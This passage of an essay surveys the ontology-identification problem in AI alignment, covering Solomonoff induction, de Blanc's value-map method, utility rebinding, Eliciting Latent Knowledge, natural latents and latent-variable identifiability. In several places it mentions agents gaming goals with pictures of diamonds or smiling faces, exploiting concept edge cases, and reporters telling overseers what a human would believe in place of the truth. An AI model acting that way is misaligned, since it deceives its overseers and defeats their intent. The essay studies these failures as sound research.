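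Both papers assume that the new hypotheses come from outside the machine. They show how a machine could accept an unfamiliar ontology it is given, but a machine meant to go beyond its designers' physics would have to think of one itself.

### Does a class of all programs avoid the problem?

Solomonoff induction seems to make this unnecessary, because it already includes every program as a hypothesis. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that this formally solves the problem of new hypotheses. When a scientist thinks of a new hypothesis, the length of its shortest program already determines its prior, and the old evidence counts as if the hypothesis had been there from the start. A hypothesis tailored to the old data usually needs a long program, so it gets little weight.

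A designer who wants to build in qubits can instead choose a programming language in which qubits are easy to describe. A world of membranes then takes more bits to describe, but only a fixed number more, so the preference for qubits is a bias that evidence can overcome.

Soares thought that a theory of learning shouldn't take today's physics for granted if machines are to learn more than their programmers know. But even a learner that considers all programs is limited to computable worlds. There are many more of these than qubit worlds, but nobody can be sure that ours is among them. Sterkenburg and de Heide go further and hold that no prior can include every possible truth, even in theory.

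The fixed number of extra bits is also less reassuring for machines that people could build. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a predictor that has seen only zeros so far. In an ordinary programming language, the shortest program that fits this data keeps printing zeros, but in a contrived language it could be one that switches to ones after the tenth digit. Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that predictors with different languages come to agree as data accumulate, and that computable approximations can stand in for the uncomputable ideal. Neth objects that these two replies conflict, because the approximations don't always converge with each other. A designer's preference for qubits might therefore always affect a real predictor's predictions, even though its effect on the ideal predictor would fade with more data.

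### Prediction in an uncomputable world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that AIXI assumes all methods of prediction are computable, but doesn't have to assume that the world is. It treats each program in Solomonoff's predictor as an expert whose advice is given some weight. On any data, the predictor's total loss is limited relative to that of every expert, even if no expert is right. So if nature contains something uncomputable, the predictor may fail to predict it, but no computable method can do better by more than a fixed amount. This includes a human scientist who reasons by any mechanical procedure, since that scientist is one of the experts.

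I find no gap in that argument, but it promises only relative success.

The coin machine's total loss is at most one bit more than that of someone who always predicts 60% heads. But after 1,000 flips with 500 heads, its loss is about 30 bits more than that of someone who knows the coin is fair, and the gap keeps growing.

The guarantee also covers the data as a whole, not every pattern in them. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) considers sequences in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. On some of these sequences, Solomonoff's predictor can fail to learn this simple pattern. Its total loss still stays within the limit, because it can make up for errors on the even bits by doing better than chance on the odd ones. The predictor does learn every computable pattern of this kind if its probabilities are rescaled at each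 step to add up to 1.

The predictor may learn such patterns slowly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, study its errors, meaning the probability it gives to the wrong bit. If a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most about 0.69k plus a constant. If a program fixes only some of the bits, the errors on those bits still shrink to zero, but for some patterns their sum grows without bound, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on does. The sum of their squares is finite, but the bound that Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove for it grows exponentially with the length of the program. For a pattern that takes 1,000 bits to describe, such a bound is of very little practical use. They prove a much better bound, which grows only polynomially, for rules that classify each bit from the bits before it and run within a fixed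 time limit.

Demski and Garrabrant worry less about uncomputable physics than about size, since an embedded agent can use only hypotheses that fit inside it. They grant that a small agent might know the true laws and the starting state of its world but be unable to work out most of the consequences. The truth would then be among its hypotheses in one sense, but applying Bayes's rule requires knowing what each hypothesis predicts. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, which works with sets of probability distributions, is partly a response to this difficulty.

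### What good prediction leaves unsettled

Realizability, the assumption that the prior gives the truth some probability, matters most when someone wants more than good predictions. Without it, according to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever, as with the tied coin hypotheses. Events it gives a 60% probability may not happen 60% of the time. It may also misjudge averages, causes and hidden quantities. The coin machine with the imaginary sensor fault predicts every record as well as anyone could, but is wrong about both hidden quantities in its model, the coin's bias and the sensor's accuracy.

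*Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009) argues that scientists never have a complete list of hypotheses, so their calculations give plausibilities, which measure how useful a hypothesis is for describing the data, not whether it is true. This is acceptable for a cosmologist but more of a problem for a machine whose goals refer to qubits, because the machine has to act on what it thinks the qubits are doing.

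The limit on loss applies only to data that actually arrive, which creates a further problem when a machine can act. The machine may correctly predict everything that happens while it leaves a valve closed, but be badly wrong about what would happen if it opened the valve. Demski and Garrabrant report that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability, and that nobody knows how well AIXI would act if that assumption failed.

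## What a change of ontology does to an agent's goals

A machine that only makes predictions can replace a refuted ontology of atoms with one of quantum fields, change its bridge rule to match, and check the result against its data. A machine whose goal mentions atoms must also reinterpret that goal, because its new model may not contain anything called an atom.

Soares gives the example of an agent scored on how much diamond it creates. Diamond is simple to define at the level of atoms, so the score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, picked diamond for the same problem because it is physically clear what counts as diamond. Suppose the agent's best model later becomes a quantum mechanical one. If the model is accurate, something in it still behaves like carbon atoms, but Soares warns that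 the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. Ontology identification is the task of finding what in the new model corresponds to carbon atoms, which the agent must do before it can count any diamond.

A machine whose goal is to make diamond needs a second function besides the bridge rule. The bridge rule takes a state of the modelled world, w, and gives an observation, while the goal function, G(w), gives an amount of diamond. If someone seals a diamond in a safe where no sensor can detect it, G still has to count it, although it makes no difference to any observation. When the model changes, the machine has to rebuild both functions, but it can test only the bridge rule against its data. An error in the new bridge rule makes its predictions fail, so it can correct the error, but an error in the new G makes it produce the wrong thing while its data still match its predictions.

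Designers could avoid the second function by stating the goal in terms of observations, but then the machine could satisfy the goal with pictures of diamonds instead of real ones, like the agent with the photograph of smiling faces.

### De Blanc's map from the new model to the old one

De Blanc (2011) made an early proposal in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He leaves the goal as its programmers wrote it and looks for a map from each state of the new model to states of the old one. The agent can then value a new state by translating it into the old model and looking up the value there.

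Both models have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix T^x gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state, so A is the model's bridge rule. The old model has matrices T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁. De Blanc looks for two maps, φ from new states to old ones and ψ from old to new. Either map can be probabilistic. For example, φ can translate a new state as a 50% chance of each of two old states.

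Good maps allow each model to stand in for the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts. The sensor readings should match too. De Blanc measures every mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, and chooses the maps that make the total as small as possible:

Σ over actions x of [D(T₁^x ‖ ψT₀^xφ) + D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

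(The printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version above follows the paper's text.) The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states that φ assigns to it.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search from ten random starting points, and the best map it found appears below. The last column shows what the same map would do to a different goal, standing on the second square from the left.

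| New square | Old square under φ | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal gives the result most people would expect. The other goal gives the agent half credit for standing in the middle, even though nobody asked for that.

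The fit is also rougher than it looks. Suppose the agent steps right from the second square to the third. If it predicts the result through the old model, it gives the third square a probability of only 28% and the fourth 72%. De Blanc's statement that translating to the other model and back nearly recovers the starting information holds for the end squares, but the middle square maps back to itself only 28% of the time.

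De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, models with different time steps, or an agent whose sensors or motors change. The maps also depend only on the structure of the models. Suppose the old model contains real diamonds and perfect fakes that look and behave the same, the agent values only the real ones, and the new model also has two such kinds. Swapping the two kinds leaves the total mismatch unchanged, so the random starting point of the search could decide which kind the agent makes.

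### Rebinding a goal and rescuing a value

Yudkowsky returned to the diamond example in *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. The article distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. Designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of, since protons turned out to consist of quarks and quarks may consist of something else. Or they may know this but be unable to find the diamonds in the machine's model. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and there is no general rule for where in a program to look for the number of diamonds.

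Designers could solve the second problem by allowing only hypotheses about classical atoms, in which a carbon atom is always an object of type 6. The goal is then to maximize the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. But after some quantum experiments, the machine will be in the same position as the one that could only believe in qubits, and its best hypothesis will be that it is in a simulation on an enormous computer built of atoms. It will try to make diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to guess what that would lead it to do. Yudkowsky points out that giving zero probability to worlds made of quarks has the same effect on behaviour as not caring what happens in them. Adding quantum hypotheses to the machine's list therefore wouldn't be enough if G gives the same number for every world without fundamental carbon atoms, because the machine would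 believe in our world but not care what happens in it.

The common-sense solution is for the machine to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding, and wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it, though de Blanc's proposal seems to count as one. Even a formula might not be enough. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same chemical bonds, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't specify whether it should count. Yudkowsky compares this with the question of how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the parts of a human mind but not others. The machine could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, and its old definition of a programmer may also depend on the old concept of a carbon atom.

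These problems could come up long before a machine discovers new physics. A machine with limited computing power would reason about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. As soon as it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, a goal defined in terms of the old representation can stop referring to diamonds.

Arbital suggests restricting the machine to hypotheses in a language that its designers can read, such as networks of causes and effects. The designers could then define diamond as whatever caused a set of labelled pictures of diamonds, or search the model for things with four similar neighbours. An anonymous commenter on the article objects that the whole problem is an artefact of the diamond example, which leads people to write down a model and point at the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that a machine that learned from its data what a programmer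 is could learn it again under the new physics. This is a good argument against writing definitions by hand. But a machine that learns from labelled pictures may learn to value whatever makes pictures look that way, and the commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* discusses what people should do when a change of ontology affects their own values. Yudkowsky recommends that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X. For example, if we valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles, we would value that motion rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and nothing is worth keeping warm. He offers this as advice, not as a fact about rational agents, because an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent.

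Some rescues are more complicated. If we had always treated the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as the same thing, we would have to decide whether to keep valuing both. Or we might have believed that heat is a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid makes warm things good. In that case, we can go back to the feeling of warmth we had before we adopted the theory and start again from there. Yudkowsky doesn't think we should look for the nearest thing to caloric that exists, which might be electricity.

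This is sensible advice for people, but it is of little use to a machine. The default applies once someone knows that X consists of Y, and de Blanc was trying to work out how a machine could find that out. Going back to an earlier feeling also requires having had one, and a machine whose designers wrote "maximize caloric" has only the formula.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, found the same difficulty in human models of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, he observes that people mostly value things they infer from their sense data, such as trees and other people, rather than the data itself. In a statistical model, such inferred quantities are called latent variables. People also want these things to actually be well, not just to look well. It's therefore unclear what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, because the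 person wants the ghosts to really be happy, but ghosts don't exist.

Wentworth shows how several ways of teaching values to an AI run into this problem. If the AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking, they will mark down worlds where mass graves appear in the news, and the AI may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, and some actions won't fit their model of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted a medieval person's. Watching what people do can also miss some of their values, because someone can care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

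The AI can use either the human's model, which may predict badly, or its own, which may lack the variables the human cares about. But Wentworth thinks some of these variables do have counterparts in the AI's model. Examining one tree gives information about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model would have a reason to notice what trees have in common.

In December 2021, Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report on a practical version of the problem. It describes an AI that predicts what a camera will show in a vault holding a diamond. The AI's model may represent that a thief has taken the diamond and left a picture of it in front of the camera. The researchers wanted to train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which people know the answer. A reporter that translates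 what the AI's model represents into answers fits these cases, but so does one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, and the trainers don't have correct answers for those cases.

The report considered many ways to favour the translator and found a possible failure for each. A commenter on *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* pointed out that a strong preference for simple reporters, one obvious approach, could rule out the translator, because it may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated AI. Another question in that discussion was how a method trained on a narrow set of factual questions could extend to cases that depend on human values, since the answers don't contain that information. The carbon-14 case is a small example of this. The center ran a prize contest for solutions in early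 2022. Later, without having solved the original problem, it turned to the more basic question of how to explain formally why a neural network behaves as it does. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth still described the question of how a network represents the structure of its environment as wide open.

### When one model must contain another's variable

Wentworth's own approach was to ask which concepts any good model would have to contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about two agents that observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂. The first agent's model contains a latent variable L, and the second agent's contains a latent variable M. The theorem uses three conditions:

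- **Agreement:** both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given L in the first model, and independent given M in the second. In other words, each latent variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out L, and so is X₂ alone.

When agreement and mediation hold, the first agent can be certain that L is a function of M, whichever M the second agent uses, if and only if L is also redundant. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

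The exact version has a short proof. If L is redundant, it equals some function f(X₁) and also some function g(X₂). Given any value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so each value of M fixes the value of L. For the other direction, the second agent could use X₁ itself as M, because once X₁ is known, nothing more about it remains to be learned. L must then be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning a function of X₂.

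Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, the molecules in either of two well-separated regions give a very good estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other. Any model that explains what the regions have in common must contain the temperature in some form, whether it describes the gas with atoms or with quantum fields.

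The first half of the proof is useful for the diamond agent because it requires only redundancy from L and mediation from M. Suppose a crystal is all one material. Either half of the crystal is enough to show whether it is diamond, although the halves also share other properties, such as their temperature. A quantum model that explains everything the halves share must therefore determine whether the crystal is diamond, even if the model's designers never mentioned diamond. A comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents* makes the same point about people and AIs in general, and adds that people often care about things that typical sensors don't reveal.

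This theorem is a considerable advance on de Blanc's method, since it applies to models of any size and doesn't depend on a search. But it proves that a translation exists without finding it. If the second agent is a machine and M is its entire internal model, the theorem guarantees only that the answer is somewhere in that model. The total amount of diamond in the world also isn't redundant, because no single region reveals it, so the machine would have to find the diamond in each place separately and add up the results.

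### How well the assumptions hold

*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a forum post from July 2026, describes two people watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. What is in the room ought to be a natural latent, but one per cent noise is enough to rule out an exact one. Suppose there is an even chance that the room contains a diamond, and each camera reports whether it does, with an independent one per cent chance of error. Every combination of reports can then occur, so no quantity except a constant can be worked out with certainty from each report on its own. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"*, a post from June 2026, notes that typical probability distributions have no exact natural latent.

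Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove an approximate version. In the camera case, one report leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The theorem guarantees that any M that fully explains the agreement between the cameras leaves at most twice that, about 0.16 bits, roughly the uncertainty of someone who is 98% sure. This is good enough for many purposes, but the error is an average over what the agents expect to happen. A machine whose goal is to maximize diamond may seek out the rare cases where its concept of diamond differs from its designers' concept, if its own is easier to satisfy there.

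A bigger problem arises when the models agree only approximately. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Wentworth and Lorell describe a channel that takes a random million-bit message as input and outputs another million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^(−50), so about 50 bits of evidence would change either agent's mind. The first agent's natural latent is the whole message, and the second's is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits.

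One commenter replied that these agents live in very different worlds, and another that a sensible agent would keep the two hypotheses separate instead of looking for one latent variable that covers both. That seems right for this example. Wentworth and Lorell also found a way to construct latents that change less when the probabilities change slightly, though they call the guarantee mediocre. But a machine changes its ontology because the new model makes some different predictions, so the theorem can apply only to observations on which the two models still agree. Classical and quantum models of a stone agree very closely but not perfectly.

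A different objection is that physics has no single ontology for agents to converge on. On this view, physics is a patchwork of theories that each work at their own scale, and the limits that connect them are often not smooth. For example, ray optics predicts infinitely bright light at the edge of a rainbow, while wave optics predicts a finite brightness for every wavelength, however short. Even the step from molecules to temperature involves choosing which details to ignore, and different observers could choose differently. If today's AI systems develop similar concepts, this may be because they all learn from photographs and text that people made at a human scale.

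Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* takes the opposite view of gases. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until only conserved quantities, such as total energy, help with prediction. He argues that this holds for an alien or a superintelligence as much as for us.

The theorem requires only that both theories predict the same X₁ and X₂, not that one turn smoothly into the other. But it assumes that the agents have already agreed on what X₁ and X₂ are, and the scale of these variables matters. A single molecule reveals almost nothing about the temperature of a gas, so temperature is a natural latent over large regions but not over single molecules. Wentworth and Lorell encounter the same issue with a die of unknown bias, and get much better results by treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500. The objection is therefore right that what counts as natural depends on a choice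 of scale. But translation need not fail once that choice is made, since a model built from quantum fields still has to account for what two large regions of gas have in common.

Diamond and temperature are also easy cases. A commenter on Wentworth's 2025 update doubted that concepts like love and humour are natural for an AI, because they may depend on how human minds work. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for having too few precisely worked examples. Wentworth lists basic questions that the theory leaves open. The theory gives conditions on the information that a high-level description must carry, but specifies much less about how a model should represent that information or what laws connect the variables. To find diamond in its own model, a machine needs to know how the model represents it.

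## What data can and cannot settle about the bridge

Even unlimited data may leave a machine with several ways to represent the world. Suppose a scale sends it the reading y = g·x, where x is the weight on the scale in grams and g is the gain, the number of units the reading rises per gram. A reading of 100 fits a gain of 2 and a weight of 50, or a gain of 4 and a weight of 25. If the machine doubles the gain and halves every weight it has inferred, it predicts the same readings, so the data identify the product of g and x but not either one separately.

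The machine can still learn that one apple weighs twice as much as another. To find the gain, it needs a fact that the readings don't contain. If the reading rises by 20 and someone tells the machine that they have just added 10 grams, it can work out that the gain is 2.

Hidden quantities that change over time allow more alternatives. In a linear state-space model, the hidden state is a list of numbers x that becomes Ax at the next step, and the sensor reads Cx. A and C are matrices, or tables of fixed coefficients. A is the physics and C is the bridge rule. For any invertible matrix T, a rival model can use the state z = Tx instead, with TAT⁻¹ as its physics and CT⁻¹ as its bridge. Its reading k steps after a starting state x₀ is

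CT⁻¹(TAT⁻¹)ᵏTx₀ = CAᵏx₀

because each T⁻¹ cancels the T next to it. The two models therefore agree on every reading forever.

For example, take a trolley that is coasting to a stop. Each second it moves forward by its current speed, and then its speed halves. A sensor reports its position. The rival model contains two quantities that never affect each other. One stays fixed, the other halves every second, and the sensor reports their sum. (The fixed quantity is the position plus twice the speed, and the fading one is minus twice the speed.)

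| Second | Position | Speed | Fixed quantity | Fading quantity | Reading in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 | −16 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 16 | −8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 | −4 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 1 | 16 | −2 | 14 |

The rival model has simpler physics and a slightly more complicated bridge. Cai had a similar choice in the tile world, where the fifth field separated the hypotheses, but no reading will separate these two models. The data do show that one quantity in the system persists and another halves every second, since both models have these two rates. They can't show whether there is a third quantity, such as the trolley's colour, that never affects the position.

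Hidden states can also be discrete. In a hidden Markov model, the state jumps at random between a few possibilities, and each state has its own probabilities for the sensor readings. Suppose a door is open or closed, and each minute it stays as it is with probability 0.9. A sensor reports 1 with probability 0.8 when the door is open and 0.1 when it is closed. A rival model has the same physics but swaps the two numbers in the bridge, so that 1 is the usual reading for a closed door. If the door is equally likely to start open or closed, both models predict a 1 in 45% of minutes, and both predict that a 1 follows another 1 about 67% of the time. Their predictions also match for longer sequences, because the models differ only in which state has which name. A preference for simplicity can't decide between them, since they are equally long.

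### Sensors that mix several factors

Most sensors respond to many things at once. A machine with two microphones might try to recover two sounds, s₁ and s₂, by assuming only that they are independent. This fails if both have the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The mixtures u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are then also independent and have that same distribution, so the machine can't tell them from the original sounds. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain that this old problem in statistics goes away for linear sensors if the hidden quantities aren't Gaussian. For example, suppose both sounds are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Then u₁ reaches its maximum only when both sounds are 1, which makes u₂ equal 0. The mixtures therefore depend on each other, so the machine can reject them.

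The problem returns, and is worse, if the sensor can combine the factors in any smooth, invertible way. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that there are then always infinitely many solutions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes a construction from Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 journal paper that turns any two variables into independent ones.

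For example, suppose the data are people's heights and weights. We can replace each person's weight with their rank among people of the same height, from 0 for the lightest to 1 for the heaviest. The ranks are spread evenly at every height, so they are independent of height, and we can work out a person's weight from their height and rank. Height and rank therefore qualify as the two hidden factors behind the data. But weight and a person's height rank among people of the same weight qualify equally well, and neither pair needs to have anything to do with the real causes, such as genes and diet.

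In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2019) studied methods that try to give each hidden factor its own number in a machine's representation. They proved that for any model with two or more independent, continuous factors, infinitely many other models produce exactly the same distribution of data from factors that are mixtures of the original ones. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish these models, so a representation that separates the factors of one model will mix the factors of another.

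*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data, but that the theorem covers arbitrary data and ignores any structure real data may have. Some methods may naturally settle on the true factors in practice, but the machine's data wouldn't show that they had.

### What makes the factors recoverable

The right kind of extra information rules out most of these alternatives. For example, the machine might also observe an auxiliary variable, such as the time of day, that changes how the factors vary. Suppose the two Gaussian sounds both have a variance of 1 by day, but the first has a variance of 4 at night. The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are independent by day, but at night their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are not independent and the machine can reject them.

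Sparsity can help in a similar way. If the machine assumes that most events change only a few factors, it should prefer a description in which switching off a radio changes only s₁ over one in which it changes both u₁ and u₂.

Interventions change one part of a system and leave the rest alone. Researchers in causal representation learning study when interventions let a learner recover hidden variables, and sometimes which of them cause which. According to the review in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), Buchholz and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can work for very general nonlinear sensors, even if the learner isn't told which hidden variable each intervention changed. Their result assumes that each intervention changes only one variable, and that the hidden variables are Gaussian and affect each other linearly. Brehmer and colleagues used pairs of observations from before and after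 a random, unknown intervention. Other methods use sequences over time or several views of the same scene.

These results usually leave some ambiguity. A learner may recover the right variables but not their order or units, so it could isolate the weight on a scale and still not know the scale's gain. The results also depend on assumptions that the learner may be unable to check. If opening the blinds makes a room both brighter and warmer, a learner that assumes each intervention changes only one variable will treat brightness and warmth as a single variable.

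*Beyond identifiability* (2026) explains that if each intervention changes one hidden variable, the number of environments needed to identify them grows in proportion to the number of variables. Interventions on several variables at once could, in principle, need far fewer. With 1,000 variables, ten experiments that each altered about half of them could give every variable its own pattern of "altered" and "unaltered", because ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 combinations. But changing several variables together destroys the simple statistical trace that single interventions leave, which many existing proofs use. Researchers have made slower progress on estimating the variables reliably from limited data than on proving that unlimited data would identify them.

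### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts its data almost perfectly has learned the law behind them. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and recorded sequences of positions, half at weekly intervals and half at six-month intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on ten million of these sequences. Its predictions for solar systems outside the training data accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

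Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little more to output the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Given 1% of the true forces for our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it further on 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described the strength of the predicted forces. They repeated the search on five samples of simulated galaxies and got five different formulas, all wrong. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. One of the formulas was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance.

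A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the right law every time. The comparison is a little unfair, because orbits alone give very little information about how strong the force is. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass makes almost no difference to the orbit. This is another version of the unknown gain. It doesn't account for formulas that get the dependence on distance wrong, though, because the orbits contain plenty of information about that.

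Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they then trained one to output the board, it often gave a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the correct one. The original training only required predicting the next move, which didn't require distinguishing between two such boards.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the coordinates enter the model. Vafa and colleagues had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. The network started with no information about which values were close together and learned this only roughly in training. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simpler simulation and varied how many past positions a model received. When a model received two positions, they could read the gravitational force from its internal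 activity almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). When it received 100, they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse (0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9).

The model that was given 100 positions also made better predictions, but it resembled Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, more than Newton, who explained them. Choosing between the models by their predictions would therefore have favoured the one that represented ellipses over the one that represented forces. Both models learned from the same kind of orbits, so the designers' limit on memory, rather than the data, led one of them to represent forces.

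But Liu and colleagues ran an easier test than Vafa and colleagues. They gave every sun the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's position. Finding the force in the network also doesn't show that the network would use it in a new task. Still, different data could separate the two approaches. If a rocket pushed a planet off course, an ellipse fitted to its old path would give bad predictions, while a calculation from the current force should still work.

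### What a capable agent has to know

A theorem about agents seems at first to give a more hopeful answer. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can reconstruct how its environment behaves. The agent has to be good at goals with up to n steps, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reconstructed probability P̂ satisfies

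|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) ÷ [(n − 1)(1 − δ)])

For a probability of one half, 101 steps and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose a lever sometimes jams. The agent can press button a and then try to have the lever work at most k times in its next 100 pulls, or press button b and try to have it work more than k times. A capable agent picks the easier option. If it switches from b to a at around k = 70, the lever works about 70% of the time. An agent that cares only about the result of its next action can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities.

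The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent observes the state completely at every step. The last assumption removes the bridge problem, because each observation is the state. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it could see only part of its environment.

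*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to that case, as long as the agent's failure rate is below one half. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. But the agent's goals still refer to the true states, so it can reach a goal without knowing that it has. It also has to know the hidden probabilities already to be good at such goals. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about observations instead, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

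The extended theorem also recovers only the physics. In its proof, the best strategy is to choose the right first action and then move at random, ignoring all observations, so the proof does not constrain what the agent believes about the link between states and observations. A designer therefore cannot use either theorem to check whether an agent has the right bridge rule.

### Structure without content

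Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. Newman (1928) objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair up their members so that related members of one always match related members of the other. For example, a diagram with a dot for each person in a group and a line between each pair of acquaintances has the same structure as the group.

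Suppose four people sit in a circle and each knows only their two neighbours. We can give a spoon, a piano, the Moon and a shoe the same structure by defining a relation that holds only between spoon and piano, piano and Moon, Moon and shoe, and shoe and spoon. So if all we know is that some relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains.

This is also a problem for a machine whose physical hypothesis uses words like "electron" only as labels for positions in a structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* reports a later version of the objection, by William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman. If a theory is consistent and its observable predictions are all true, replacing its theoretical terms with "there are some things and relations such that" produces a claim that is automatically true as long as the world contains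 enough things. Beyond its observable predictions, the theory then constrains only how many things the world contains.

Some philosophers reply that only natural or causal relations should count. Others keep fixed the meaning of terms that apply to both visible and hidden things, such as "extended". Demopoulos rejected both replies. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of Russell's view. On one, we know only how many things there are. On the other, we know how the world's objects are related but not which object is which, and this knowledge is far from trivial. The machine with the door is in roughly the second position. It knows that there are two states and how often they change, but not which one is "open".

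Penalizing description length removes most of Newman's invented relations, because specifying an arbitrary relation between 1,000 objects can take a million bits, one for each ordered pair. The penalty doesn't remove the rival model of the trolley, which is about as simple as the original.

### Can a rock run any program?

In 1988 Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation. Outside influences keep changing a rock slightly, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. If we call every state it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and every state in the other minutes B, then the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just like a machine that alternates between two states. The same method works for any finite program without inputs. John Searle drew a similar conclusion in 1990, and in a common version of the argument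 a waterfall plays chess. Putnam's argument generalizes the worry that an agent with a strange enough bridge could conclude that it is a rock.

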